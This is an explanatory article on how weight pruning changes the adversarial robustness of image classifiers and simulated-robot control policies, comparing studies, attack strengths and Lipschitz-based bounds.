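# How weight sparsity affects the adversarial robustness of neural networks

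## What pruning and adversarial robustness are, and how each is measured

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an answer using numerical weights learned in training. Pruning sets some of those weights to zero, usually to make the network smaller or reduce the computation it needs. Adversarial robustness is the network's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone slightly alters the input to cause a mistake. Researchers often find that removing a moderate share of the weights leaves robustness unchanged or improves it, but that removing nearly all of them sharply reduces it.

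*Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) calls earlier findings on pruning and robustness contradictory. One study it cites removed individual small weights and found that heavy pruning reduced robustness even though ordinary accuracy held up. Another removed larger structures from ordinarily trained networks and found that robustness improved. Such studies can differ in what they prune, how they train the networks and how they attack them, so any comparison has to take those choices into account.

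### How pruning works

*What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2020), a review of 81 papers, represents a pruned network as f(x; M ⊙ W′), where x is the input and W′ is the list of weights. M is a binary mask, a list of the same length with a 1 for every weight to keep and a 0 for every weight to remove. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, so each 0 in the mask holds the matching weight at zero. Sparsity is the share of weights that are zero. The dense network is the unpruned network used for comparison.

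Magnitude pruning, a simple and very common way to choose the mask, sets the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero, on the assumption that removing them does the least harm. Han, Tran and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, set out the procedure from which most later methods derive. They trained a network, removed every weight below a threshold, and then retrained the remaining weights, a step many papers call fine-tuning. When they pruned AlexNet, an image classifier with 61 million weights, without retraining, accuracy began to drop with about a third of the weights left. Retraining let them prune to about a tenth of the weights before accuracy began to drop.

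One-shot pruning reaches the target sparsity in a single cut, whereas iterative pruning alternates smaller cuts with retraining. Han and colleagues could shrink AlexNet to a fifth of its weights in one step, or to a ninth in several, without losing accuracy. Iterative pruning's advantage may be smaller when the aim is robustness. *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 26 methods that try to preserve robustness, cites several comparisons that found negligible differences between the two schedules.

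Pruning methods also differ in how they distribute cuts across layers. Uniform allocation removes the same share of weights from every layer, while global allocation ranks all weights together, so some layers lose far more than others. Han and colleagues set a separate threshold for each layer and kept 84% of the weights in AlexNet's first layer and 9% in its largest. Piras and colleagues measured how allocation affects robustness in ResNet18, a mid-sized image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. At 99% sparsity, the network classified 30.04% of test images correctly under attack after plain magnitude pruning, and 36.98% after pruning with a rule that gave each layer its own sparsity. Both pruned networks had the same number of weights, so that number alone cannot explain the difference.

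Unstructured pruning removes individual weights, while structured pruning removes whole neurons, filters or channels. A filter is a small block of weights that a convolutional network slides across the image. The gains from structured pruning are easier to realize on ordinary hardware because what remains is a smaller dense network, but structured pruning tends to reduce accuracy more. At 90% sparsity on CIFAR-10, three of the four methods that Piras and colleagues tested in both forms gave lower clean and robust accuracy when they removed filters rather than individual weights.

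### Compression ratios and sparsity

Many papers report a compression ratio, the original number of weights divided by the number kept. The conversion is sparsity = 1 − 1/ratio.

| Compression ratio | Sparsity | Weights kept out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 50% | 500,000 |
| 4x | 75% | 250,000 |
| 10x | 90% | 100,000 |
| 20x | 95% | 50,000 |
| 56x | 98.21% | 17,857 |
| 100x | 99% | 10,000 |
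| 108x | 99.07% | 9,259 |

The same increase in sparsity removes a larger fraction of the remaining weights when a network is already sparse. Going from 0% to 50% sparsity halves the number of weights, and so does going from 90% to 95%. In *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tested two small digit classifiers with sparsities of 98.21% and 99.07%. These sparsities differ by less than one percentage point, but the first network keeps nearly twice the share of its weights that the second does. A graph with sparsity on its horizontal axis therefore squeezes the largest proportional cuts together at the right-hand edge, where a decline spread over several halvings can look like a sudden collapse.

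The terms used in pruning papers can also mislead readers. Blalock and colleagues found many papers that use "compression ratio" for the share of weights removed, and others in which "pruned %" means the share remaining.

### Attacks and budgets

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately changed so that the network misclassifies it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to show why small changes can suffice. A linear model outputs a weighted sum of its n inputs. If an attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction that raises the sum, the output moves by ε·m·n, where m is the average absolute weight, so the total effect grows with the number of inputs even though each one changes only slightly. Pruning sets weights to zero, which makes m smaller. This is one reason to expect pruning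 to improve robustness, although it also removes part of the signal that the model needs.

The perturbation budget is the largest change that the attacker may make, and its meaning depends on how the change is measured. An l∞ budget limits the change to each pixel separately. An l2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. For a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, an l∞ budget of 0.1 lets the attacker change all 784 pixels by 0.1 each, which gives an l2 length of 2.8. An attacker with an l2 budget of 2.8 could instead turn seven pixels from black to white, which exceeds the l∞ budget.

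Four attacks recur in the pruning literature:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step. It computes how the network's loss (a number that grows as the prediction gets worse) changes with each pixel, and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss: x + ε·sign(∇ₓL).
- PGD, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps of this kind and returns to the permitted region whenever a step leaves it.
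- AutoAttack runs four different attacks, among them a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.
- DeepFool has no fixed budget. It treats the network as linear near the input, moves to the point where that approximation places the boundary between two answers, and repeats until the answer changes.

### Natural and adversarial training

Natural training minimises the loss on unaltered examples. Adversarial training minimises it on inputs perturbed to make it large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a problem with two levels:

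min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the weights, y for the correct label, δ for the perturbation and E for the average over examples. The inner maximisation is the attack, which PGD approximates during training. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights so that even the worst perturbation within the budget does little harm. In the earlier experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, training on FGSM examples cut a digit classifier's error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Gains on harder images were more modest: the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks. Prolonged adversarial training can also produce robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls on test data while it still rises on the training data.

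A network may be trained both before and after pruning. Retraining on unaltered examples can undo the robustness gained from earlier adversarial training, so researchers need to state the training method used at each stage.

### Two measures of robustness, and why weak attacks flatter a network

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on unaltered inputs. The minimum perturbation is the smallest change to an input found to alter the network's answer, and papers usually average it over many inputs. A larger value means a more robust network.

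Robust accuracy and average minimum perturbation can lead to different rankings of the same networks. For example, if network A needs perturbations of 0.05 and 0.50 to misclassify two images, and network B needs 0.15 for both, A has the larger average, 0.275 against 0.15. But with a budget of 0.10, A still classifies only one of the images correctly, while B classifies both correctly. Similarly, in a 56x-compressed classifier that Guo and colleagues tested, robust accuracy rose while the average minimum perturbation fell. The ranking by robust accuracy can also change with the budget. Piras and colleagues compared three pruning methods over a range of budgets and found that a different method had the highest robust accuracy at small, medium and large perturbations.

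Both measures depend on the strength of the attack. A successful attack proves that a damaging perturbation exists, but an attack can also fail because it searched poorly. The reported number is therefore an upper limit on the true robustness, and a weak attack sets that limit too high. FGSM is especially prone to this because, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, it was designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest perturbation.

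In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) compared FGSM's estimates of the minimum perturbation with those of the DeepFool attack on six image classifiers. FGSM's estimates were roughly 3.5 to 25 times as large. Part of the difference comes from how they made the comparison. For FGSM they used the budget that fooled a network on 90% of images, while for DeepFool they used an average over images. They also measured both in l2, the norm in which DeepFool searches and FGSM does not. These choices probably don't fully explain the larger ratios.

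PGD is far stronger, but it can also overestimate robustness. Piras and colleagues compared published PGD results for pruned CIFAR-10 networks with their own AutoAttack tests at matching or similar sparsities. The published figures were 1.7 to 6.4 percentage points higher. For one ResNet18 at 90% sparsity, the published figure was 49.30%, compared with 42.93% under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack tests used newly trained networks, so some of the gap may reflect differences in training. Still, an error of that size could make a small loss of robustness after pruning look like a gain.

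### Margin and Lipschitz constant

Attacks can show that a network fails, but they cannot prove that it is robust. A mathematical guarantee of robustness uses two quantities, the margin and the Lipschitz constant. The margin is the gap between the scores of the predicted class and the runner-up. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. If the constant is 5, changing the input by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.5.

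A perturbation can change the predicted class only if it reduces the margin to zero, so it must be at least as large as the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant of the score gap. With more than two classes, the bound is the smallest of these ratios across all rival classes. Guo and colleagues use a local Lipschitz constant, which holds only within some radius R of the input, so their guarantee doesn't extend beyond R.

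Pruning can raise or lower this ratio, as a two-class example shows. Let the score of class A minus that of class B be 3x₁ + 4x₂, so that the network predicts A whenever the result is positive. In l2 the Lipschitz constant is √(3² + 4²) = 5. For the input (1, 0.5) the margin is 3 + 2 = 5, and no perturbation shorter than 5/5 = 1 changes the prediction. Magnitude pruning removes the smaller weight and leaves 4x₂. The constant drops to 4, but the margin drops to 2, so the guaranteed distance shrinks to 0.5. For the input (−0.2, 1), the same pruning raises the margin from 3.4 to 4 and the distance from 0.68 to 1.

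A smaller Lipschitz constant therefore makes a network more robust only where the margin does not shrink in proportion. How much pruning reduces the constant also depends on the norm. In the example, the constant for an l∞ attacker is the sum of absolute weights, which pruning cuts from 7 to 4, while the constant for an l2 attacker falls only from 5 to 4. The guaranteed distance is exact in a linear model, but in a deep network it is a lower bound on the minimum perturbation, which may be much larger. This bound is often loose when the constant comes from multiplying bounds for the separate layers.

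### Rising, holding and falling more slowly

"Pruning preserves robustness" can refer to three different results. The benchmark by Piras and colleagues includes an example of each, all from networks adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with AutoAttack at an l∞ budget of 8/255. The three pruning methods account for robustness when selecting weights. HYDRA learns an importance score for each weight from the adversarial loss, RADMM solves an optimisation problem that shrinks weights before pruning, and MAD estimates how much each weight matters under attack. VGG16 is another image classifier.

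| Method and network | Sparsity | Clean accuracy, dense to pruned | Robust accuracy, dense to pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| HYDRA, VGG16 | 90% | 78.12% to 78.31% | 42.78% to 43.81% |
| RADMM, ResNet18 | 90% | 79.06% to 80.54% | 44.42% to 43.68% |
| MAD, VGG16 | 99% | 76.06% to 43.35% | 40.30% to 25.90% |

With HYDRA, robust accuracy rises by one percentage point on one network. This is weak evidence of a real improvement, because with 10,000 test images each figure has a sampling error of about half a point. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) reports a broader gain, in which a network with 80% sparsity outperformed its dense counterpart at nearly every strength of FGSM and PGD on two image collections. With RADMM, robust accuracy stays roughly the same, so the network can be made smaller with little loss of robustness, but this doesn't show that sparsity itself protects against attacks.

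The MAD network became much less robust. Its clean accuracy fell further still, by 33 points against 14, and this can pass for a benefit if one looks at the wrong ratio. Of the images that the dense network classified correctly, 53% survived the attack; for the pruned network the share was 60%, although it had lost more than a third of its robust accuracy. (Piras and colleagues had trouble reproducing MAD's published CIFAR-10 results, so its losses here may overstate what the method does at its best.)

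## Image classifiers pruned in rounds: the 2018 experiment by Guo and colleagues

In early 2018, two workshop papers drew opposite conclusions about whether pruning makes image classifiers easier to attack. Later that year, Guo and colleagues found both effects in the same networks. As they removed more weights, robustness first rose and then, past a threshold sparsity, fell sharply. They supported this with a theorem about linear classifiers and experiments on four kinds of deep network. However, their l∞ attacks took only a single gradient step, so how much of the rise to believe depends heavily on later tests with stronger attacks.

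### Design of the experiment

Guo and colleagues used natural training throughout. For each architecture, they trained ten dense networks from different random starting weights, which let them measure how much results varied between networks.

| Network | Layers with weights | Images | Clean accuracy when dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | 3 fully connected | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.20% |
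| LeNet-5 | 2 convolutional, 2 fully connected | MNIST | 99.11% |
| VGG-like | 12 convolutional, 2 fully connected | CIFAR-10 | 93.01% |
| ResNet-32 | 31 convolutional, 1 fully connected | CIFAR-10 | 92.89% |

They then set the smallest third of the weights in each layer to zero, retrained the rest, and repeated both steps. Removed weights stayed at zero. After m rounds the sparsity is about 1 − (2/3)^m, or 33% after one round, 70% after three, 91% after six and 99.2% after twelve. After sixteen rounds, a linear two-class classifier had two of its 784 weights left. In the CIFAR-10 networks, they kept the first and last layers dense to avoid an early loss of clean accuracy.

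Guo and colleagues measured robust accuracy with FGSM and with a variant that takes a random step first, both at an l∞ budget of 0.1. They measured the average minimum l2 perturbation with DeepFool and with an attack by Carlini and Wagner that uses numerical optimisation to search for the smallest successful change. An image the network already misclassifies counts as zero in this average, so a loss of clean accuracy also lowers the average.

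### The theorem for linear classifiers

A linear classifier for two classes computes a score wᵀx, the sum of the pixel values x weighted by w, and answers according to the sign of the score. Guo and colleagues assume that the two classes are equally common and that the classifier has the same clean accuracy t on each. If A is the average absolute score of the images that it classifies correctly, their result amounts to:

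average minimum l2 perturbation = t · A / ‖w‖₂

robust accuracy under an l∞ attack ≤ t · A / (ε‖w‖₁)

Here ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squared weights, ‖w‖₁ is the sum of absolute weights, and ε is the l∞ budget.

The first line uses the ratio of the margin (the absolute score) to the Lipschitz constant (‖w‖₂), which in a linear model is the exact distance to the boundary. The second line uses the fact that an l∞ attack can change a linear score by up to ε‖w‖₁, so a correctly classified image stays correctly classified only if its absolute score is larger than that. Markov's inequality then limits the share of such images, because a nonnegative quantity with average A can exceed a value v in at most a share A/v of cases.

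A small example shows why sparsity matters for one norm but not the other. Suppose the average images of the two classes differ by 3, 2 and 1 in three pixels, and the classifier's weights are also 3, 2 and 1. The table shows the effect of removing the smallest weights one at a time, assuming the class averages stay the same.

| Weights | A | A / ‖w‖₁ (for l∞) | A / ‖w‖₂ (for l2) |
|---|---|---|---|
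| 3, 2, 1 | 7.0 | 1.17 | 1.87 |
| 3, 2, 0 | 6.5 | 1.30 | 1.80 |
| 3, 0, 0 | 4.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The l∞ ratio is largest when all the weight is on the pixel that best separates the classes, so each cut raises it. The l2 ratio is largest when the weights are proportional to the differences between the classes. Those differences usually span many pixels, and a dense classifier may already have close to those weights.

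For l∞, though, the theorem gives only an upper bound, and pruning can raise that bound without changing robust accuracy. Suppose that clean accuracy is 100% and that an image must score above 1 to stay correctly classified under attack. An average score of 0.6 then gives a bound of 60%. Robust accuracy is 60% if 60% of images score just above 1 and the rest score close to zero, but it is zero if every image scores exactly 0.6. If pruning raised every score from 0.6 to 0.9, the bound would rise to 90% and robust accuracy would stay at zero. A sparse linear classifier can therefore be more robust, but whether it is depends on how the scores are distributed.

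Guo and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell 1s from 7s and to recognise all ten digits. In both tasks, robust accuracy rose with sparsity until clean accuracy began to suffer, while the average minimum l2 perturbation stayed level or fell. In the two-class task, the first round of pruning lowered that average, as measured with DeepFool, from 2.0103 to 2.0009. The drop is less than half a percent but exceeds the variation between networks, which was about 0.002. With ten classes, the theorem gives upper bounds for both measures, so the l2 result depends more on the experiment.

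### Where the gain turns into a loss

In deep networks, Guo and colleagues found that robustness under the two norms rose and fell together. Robust accuracy and the average minimum perturbation both increased with pruning, then dropped once sparsity passed a threshold. They explain the rise with a second theorem, which bounds the Lipschitz constant of a deep network. One reviewer doubted the proof because robustness fell so abruptly in the experiments. The theorem is compatible with that drop because it doesn't limit how far pruning may shrink the margin.

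The l2 results for ResNet-32 are less certain than the others. On this network, DeepFool failed on some images and made little progress after its first step, so it may have overestimated the minimum perturbation.

Guo and colleagues report most of their results for pruned weights only as curves, but they give exact figures for the rise and fall in a related experiment. In that experiment, they used a penalty during training to push more of the neurons' outputs to zero instead of removing weights. The first row for each network shows the version trained without the penalty.

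| Network | Outputs at zero before the last layer | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, FGSM | Average minimum perturbation, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | 45.25% | 98.20% | 28.62% | 1.3213 |
| LeNet-300-100 | 75.92% | 98.27% | 39.93% | 1.5903 |
| LeNet-300-100 | 95.22% | 97.96% | 20.98% | 1.1440 |
| LeNet-5 | 51.26% | 99.11% | 73.88% | 2.7831 |
| LeNet-5 | 97.54% | 99.19% | 77.29% | 3.1688 |
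| LeNet-5 | 99.64% | 99.10% | 67.41% | 2.0799 |

LeNet-300-100 was less robust than the version without the penalty when about 95% of its outputs were zero, while LeNet-5 was still more robust at 97.54%. The turning point therefore differs between the two networks. In the last row, LeNet-5's average minimum perturbation has fallen by a quarter, but its clean accuracy has barely changed.

Guo and colleagues also tested two ready-made sparse networks against the dense networks supplied with them. Both sparse networks came from dynamic network surgery, a pruning method that lets a removed weight return if its value grows again during retraining.

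| Network | Sparsity | Robust accuracy under FGSM, dense to pruned | Average minimum perturbation under DeepFool, dense to pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | 98.21% | 26.63% to 38.23% | 1.3899 to 1.1058 |
| LeNet-5 | 99.07% | 78.87% to 67.91% | 2.7226 to 1.7383 |

LeNet-5 became less robust on both measures. LeNet-300-100's accuracy under FGSM rose by nearly 12 points, but the average change DeepFool needed to fool it shrank by a fifth. LeNet-300-100 had therefore passed its threshold sparsity as measured by DeepFool, but not as measured by FGSM.

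The linear theorem suggests that the split may arise because having few weights left weakens an attacker who must spread small changes over all the pixels more than one who can make larger changes to a few. But the split could also arise because robust accuracy and average minimum perturbation can rank networks differently, even within a single norm. Each row compares only one pair of networks, which is too few to separate these explanations.

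In the networks they pruned themselves, Guo and colleagues also found that robustness could fall sharply before clean accuracy did, especially when measured in the l2 norm. Someone who prunes a network until its clean accuracy begins to drop may therefore have already made it easier to attack.

### Opposite results at nearly the same sparsity

*Adversarial Robustness of Pruned Neural Networks* (2018), one of the two workshop papers, reported only a loss of robustness. Wang, Ding and colleagues trained a digit classifier with three convolutional layers for ten epochs (passes through the training data), removed 98% of its weights in one step, and retrained it for another ten epochs. Clean accuracy stayed at 99.0%, but robust accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 0.1 fell from 70.3% to 47.1%. The ready-made LeNet-300-100 had gained robust accuracy at almost the same sparsity, on the same images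 and with the same attack and budget.

A reviewer of Guo and colleagues' paper complained that it left conflicts of this kind unexplained. Several differences in method could explain this one. Wang and colleagues pruned once and ranked the weights of all layers together, whereas the ready-made network was repeatedly pruned and retrained. The type of network may matter too, since LeNet-5, which is also convolutional, lost accuracy under FGSM at 99.07% sparsity.

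Wang and colleagues also chose, for each pruning method, the smallest network that kept its clean accuracy, which favours sparsities at which robustness may already have fallen. Their results for naturally trained networks therefore show that heavy pruning can reduce robustness with little or no loss of clean accuracy, but they don't show what lighter pruning would have done. Similarly, a larger network on CIFAR-10 with 94% of its weights removed lost 11 to 20 points of accuracy under FGSM, depending on the attack budget, but only half a point of clean accuracy.

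Much lighter pruning produced some gains. Jordao and Pedrini (2021), in *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, removed whole filters or layers from CIFAR-10 classifiers and retrained them on unaltered images for 200 epochs. After they removed 10% of the filters in ResNet56, its accuracy under FGSM at 8/255 rose from 21.60% to 25.28%. The same procedure raised MobileNetV2's accuracy by 0.64 points and lowered VGG16's by 2.21 points. *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices* (2024) notes that this work did not investigate the effect of the pruning rate. The results therefore can't show at what pruning rate a gain would become a loss.

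Some of the gain may come from the extra training. The pruned ResNet56 was trained for 200 more epochs than the dense network Jordao and Pedrini compared it with. They also trained the pruned architecture from new random weights for two different lengths of time, and it outperformed the dense network by 3.64 points in one case and 1.64 in the other. Training length, or chance variation between runs, can therefore shift the result by two points, more than half of the reported gain.

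Guo and colleagues also tested removing one filter at a time without retraining. For about 80% of the filters, removal raised accuracy under FGSM while lowering clean accuracy by no more than one percentage point. The share fell to 8% when no drop in clean accuracy was allowed. Removing a filter can therefore improve accuracy under attack without retraining, but these percentages count every improvement, however tiny.

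### Iterative attacks

A higher FGSM score can mean that damaging perturbations have become rarer, or only that a single step finds fewer of them. The second effect is a known problem with other kinds of compression. *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices* cites work on binary-weight networks, where coarse rounding made the gradients less useful to an attacker and so made the networks look more robust. Guo and colleagues also found a gain below the threshold with iterative attacks in l2, which is some evidence that the improvement is real, but they had no comparable test in l∞.

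Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2018), in *To Compress or Not to Compress*, found that pruning gave little protection against iterative attacks. They pruned two small classifiers, LeNet5 and CifarNet, with dynamic network surgery and retrained them for 300 to 350 epochs. One attack applied FGSM twelve times with a setting of 0.02. If each step can move a pixel by 0.02 from its previous value, as their description suggests, the total change could reach 0.24. In CifarNet, pruning gave limited protection near the sparsity at which clean accuracy starts to fall. They attribute this protection to reduced overfitting, and conclude that compressing a classifier may add little security.

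Accuracy also rose slightly when Zhao and colleagues attacked sparse networks with images crafted on the dense one. Jordao and Pedrini found a larger effect when they crafted images on either the pruned or the unpruned ResNet56 and used them against the other. The network under attack still classified about a third of the images correctly, compared with 25.28% in a direct attack on the pruned network. These results show that pruning changed the network enough to make some transferred attacks fail, but they provide little evidence about attacks by someone who has the pruned network itself.

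Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle (2021) give the fullest set of figures for l∞ in *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries*. They object that experiments with one perturbation budget and one pruning method, like those of Guo and colleagues, can't support a general claim. Their study covers nine pruning methods and four budgets for each attack. They repeatedly halved the number of remaining weights, retrained to convergence after every cut, and averaged five runs per setting. The table gives robust accuracy under 40-step PGD for a naturally trained ResNet18 on Imagenette, a collection of photographs in ten classes. The network was pruned by magnitude, with all weights ranked together.

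| l∞ budget | Dense | 50% sparsity | 75% | 87.5% | 93.75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 85.57% | 86.21% | 86.58% | 86.82% | 86.01% |
| 0.125/255 | 74.61% | 75.00% | 75.23% | 74.61% | 72.19% |
| 0.25/255 | 68.52% | 69.53% | 69.53% | 67.89% | 62.66% |
| 0.5/255 | 55.23% | 56.88% | 56.25% | 52.42% | 42.81% |
| 1/255 | 34.77% | 37.73% | 34.69% | 25.78% | 15.78% |

The rise and fall also appears here under a much stronger attack than FGSM, but the evidence for the rise is weaker than the evidence for the fall. The largest gain is between 2.5 and 3 points (the paper lists it as 2.50, although its two accuracies differ by 2.96). Merkle and colleagues tested these networks on only 256 images, which gives a standard error of about three points for an accuracy near 35%. Averaging five runs and reusing the same images should make the comparison more precise than that suggests,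 but the true gain could still plausibly be zero. Chance can hardly explain the 19-point loss in the bottom right corner.

The threshold sparsity also depends on the perturbation budget. At 87.5% sparsity, the pruned network matched the dense one at the smallest budget but was nine points worse at the largest. At 93.75%, clean accuracy was still slightly above that of the dense network, but robust accuracy at 1/255 had fallen by more than half. Clean accuracy is therefore an unreliable guide to robustness under PGD as well.

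Guo and colleagues saw the sharpest losses in l2, but Merkle and colleagues did not. Under the Carlini and Wagner l2 attack, at one of its budgets, their dense ResNet18 kept 34.45% accuracy, almost the same as under PGD at 1/255. At 93.75% sparsity, the pruned network kept 23.59% against the l2 attack and 15.78% against PGD. At high compression ratios, some of their filter-pruned networks were even more robust in l2 than the dense network, a result that they call intriguing and do not explain.

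### Ordinary perturbation budgets

The perturbation budgets in the Imagenette test are small. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) runs 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, a common test on CIFAR-10. The largest budget in the table above is an eighth of 8/255, and it already reduced the dense network's accuracy to 34.77%.

At larger budgets, naturally trained networks have almost no robustness for pruning to improve. When Wang and colleagues attacked their digit classifiers with 40-step PGD at a budget of 0.3, the dense network classified 0.3% of the images correctly and the pruned one classified none. On CIFAR-10, pruning reduced accuracy under PGD from 0.5% to zero. The same dense networks scored far higher under FGSM, with the digit classifier reaching 13.6% at the same budget. The gain of 3.68 points that Jordao and Pedrini report at 8/255 also comes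 from FGSM, and it may largely disappear under an attack with more steps.

*Domain-Aware Pruning*, a more recent paper, found much larger gains under PGD. The experiment used PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. At the third of five attack strengths, networks with 80% sparsity kept 69.32% accuracy on the kinds of image used in training, compared with 35.52% for dense networks. On kinds not used in training, accuracy was 46.24% for the sparse networks and 24.38% for the dense ones. The advantage shrank at the highest strengths, where both sparse and dense networks failed.

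Sparsity may not be the main cause of this improvement. The method learns which weights to keep while training the network to cope with unfamiliar kinds of image, so it changes more than the number of weights. Testing a dense network with the same training objective, or a network pruned to 80% by magnitude, would help separate the effect of sparsity from that of the training. Another reason for caution is that the attack may have been weak. If the dense networks had only natural training, their 35.52% accuracy under PGD suggests an attack budget well below the one that reduced the accuracy of Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network to 0.5%.

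Guo and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, and neither did the other four studies of naturally trained networks from 2018 and 2021. Piras and colleagues used it on adversarially trained networks, which start with considerable robustness at 8/255. For naturally trained networks, the evidence supports at most a small gain from moderate pruning at small l∞ budgets, and no gain has been demonstrated against PGD or AutoAttack at ordinary budgets.

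## Pruned control policies: smaller weight norms and the Lipschitz explanation

Guo and colleagues attributed the gains in their image classifiers to a smaller Lipschitz constant. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, give a fuller version of this explanation for neural networks that control simulated robots. They prove that removing weights cannot raise an upper bound on the damage an attacker can do, and they find that pruned controllers often earn more reward under attack. But the proof does not establish the title's claim, because a network can become less robust even as the bound falls.

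### Attacks on what a controller observes

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Its policy, here a neural network, turns each observation into probabilities for the possible actions. Pedley and colleagues consider an attacker who alters the observation but not the world. If a robot's knee is at 10 degrees, for example, the policy may receive a reading of 11 degrees while the physics continues from the true 10. The alteration must stay within a perturbation budget ε. Small errors can build up over time, so one bad step may make the robot fall much later.

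The robustness gap is the expected total reward without an attack minus that under the strongest attack, with later rewards counting for less. A poor controller can also have a small gap. For example, a policy that ignores its observations has a gap of zero, because altering them doesn't change its actions.

### The surrogate bound

The proof starts from an earlier result that the robustness gap is at most α times the largest change the attacker can cause in the policy's action probabilities. The factor α depends on the size of the rewards and on how much weight future rewards get. In the robot experiments, the network outputs an average action, and the policy adds random variation of a fixed size. The change in the probabilities is then at most a constant c times the distance the attacker can move the average action. That distance is at most the network's Lipschitz constant times ε.

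Pedley and colleagues replace the Lipschitz constant with a larger quantity, L̃, that is easier to compute. For activation functions such as ReLU, which never magnify a change, this gives:

robustness gap ≤ α · c · L̃ · ε

L̃ = product over all layers of min{ ‖W‖_F , √(‖W‖₁ · ‖W‖∞) }

W is a layer's weight matrix. The Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. ‖W‖₁ is the largest sum of absolute values in any column, and ‖W‖∞ is the largest such sum in any row. Both expressions in the braces are at least as large as the layer's l2 operator norm, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. Multiplying these per-layer bounds across the layers therefore gives an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network.

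Both expressions depend only on the absolute values of the weights, and neither increases when a weight shrinks towards zero. Pruning any of the weights therefore either lowers L̃ or leaves it unchanged.

With the settings used in the experiments, the bound is probably too loose to guarantee anything about the resulting policies. The paper's discount factor of 0.99 makes α about 19,800 times the largest reward per step, although the gap can never exceed 200 times that reward. The random variation has a standard deviation of 0.1, which makes c about 4, and the budget in Hopper is 0.075. With these values, the bound is below the 200-fold maximum only if L̃ is below about 0.034. A policy with such a small L̃ would hardly respond to its observations. For comparison, the 256-by-256 layers start as scaled orthogonal matrices. Before scaling, such a matrix has an operator norm of 1, but its contribution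 to L̃ is typically about 14.

Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose. They also derive a tighter bound from the network's derivatives at a given observation, but they have no guarantee that pruning lowers it.

### Lost performance against a smaller gap

A second theorem adds the cost of pruning. Regret is the amount by which a policy's expected reward falls short of that of a comparison policy, such as the best possible one. For the pruned policy, the theorem states:

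regret under attack ≤ regret of the dense policy without attack + α · c · S · ‖Δθ‖ + α · c · L̃′ · ε

Δθ is the vector of removed weights, and ‖Δθ‖ is its l2 norm. S measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its weights along the path from the dense network to the pruned one. L̃′ is the surrogate bound after pruning. The middle term is the reward that the policy may lose through pruning, and the last term is the bound on the robustness gap. As pruning proceeds, the last term falls while ‖Δθ‖ grows, so the total may be smallest at some intermediate sparsity.

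Pedley and colleagues use the middle term to explain why magnitude pruning works well, since removing the smallest weights keeps ‖Δθ‖ small. This also limits the benefit, because the squared Frobenius norm of a layer falls by exactly the sum of the squares of the removed weights. Pruning that changes the network only slightly therefore lowers this norm only slightly. The table shows the effect for a layer with normally distributed weights centred on zero. The figures for random pruning are approximate averages.

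| Sparsity | Frobenius norm left after magnitude pruning | Frobenius norm left after random pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 98% | 77% |
| 70% | 89% | 55% |
| 90% | 66% | 32% |

The alternative expression in L̃, which uses row and column sums, falls faster. At 40% sparsity, magnitude pruning lowers it by about 13% in a large layer of this kind. Trained weights may be distributed differently, but moderate magnitude pruning alone seems unlikely to reduce the norms dramatically.

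### Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah

Pedley and colleagues tested pruning on three simulated robots rewarded for moving forward. Hopper has one leg, and Walker2d and HalfCheetah have two. The policies had two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Pruning began a quarter of the way through training and removed weights gradually while the remaining weights continued to be trained. The dense comparison policies were trained with an extra penalty on how much altered observations could change their actions. Each setting had five training runs.

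In Hopper, reward under attack rose until about 40% of the weights were pruned. Beyond that, the loss of ordinary performance outweighed the gain. HalfCheetah kept its ordinary performance up to about 70% sparsity. In Walker2d, robustness rose at first but collapsed past 50% sparsity. Pedley and colleagues attribute the difference to the robots' dynamics, because Walker2d is less stable and small errors matter more.

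In Hopper, pruning helped most against two of the four attacks, by several hundred reward points at sparsities of 40% to 60%. One of these two attacks looks for the observation that most changes the policy's action probabilities. L̃ bounds that change, so under the norm explanation, pruning should help against this attack. Gains were smaller and less consistent against an attack that steers the robot towards states with low expected reward. Pruning also improved Hopper's robustness when training did not include the extra penalty.

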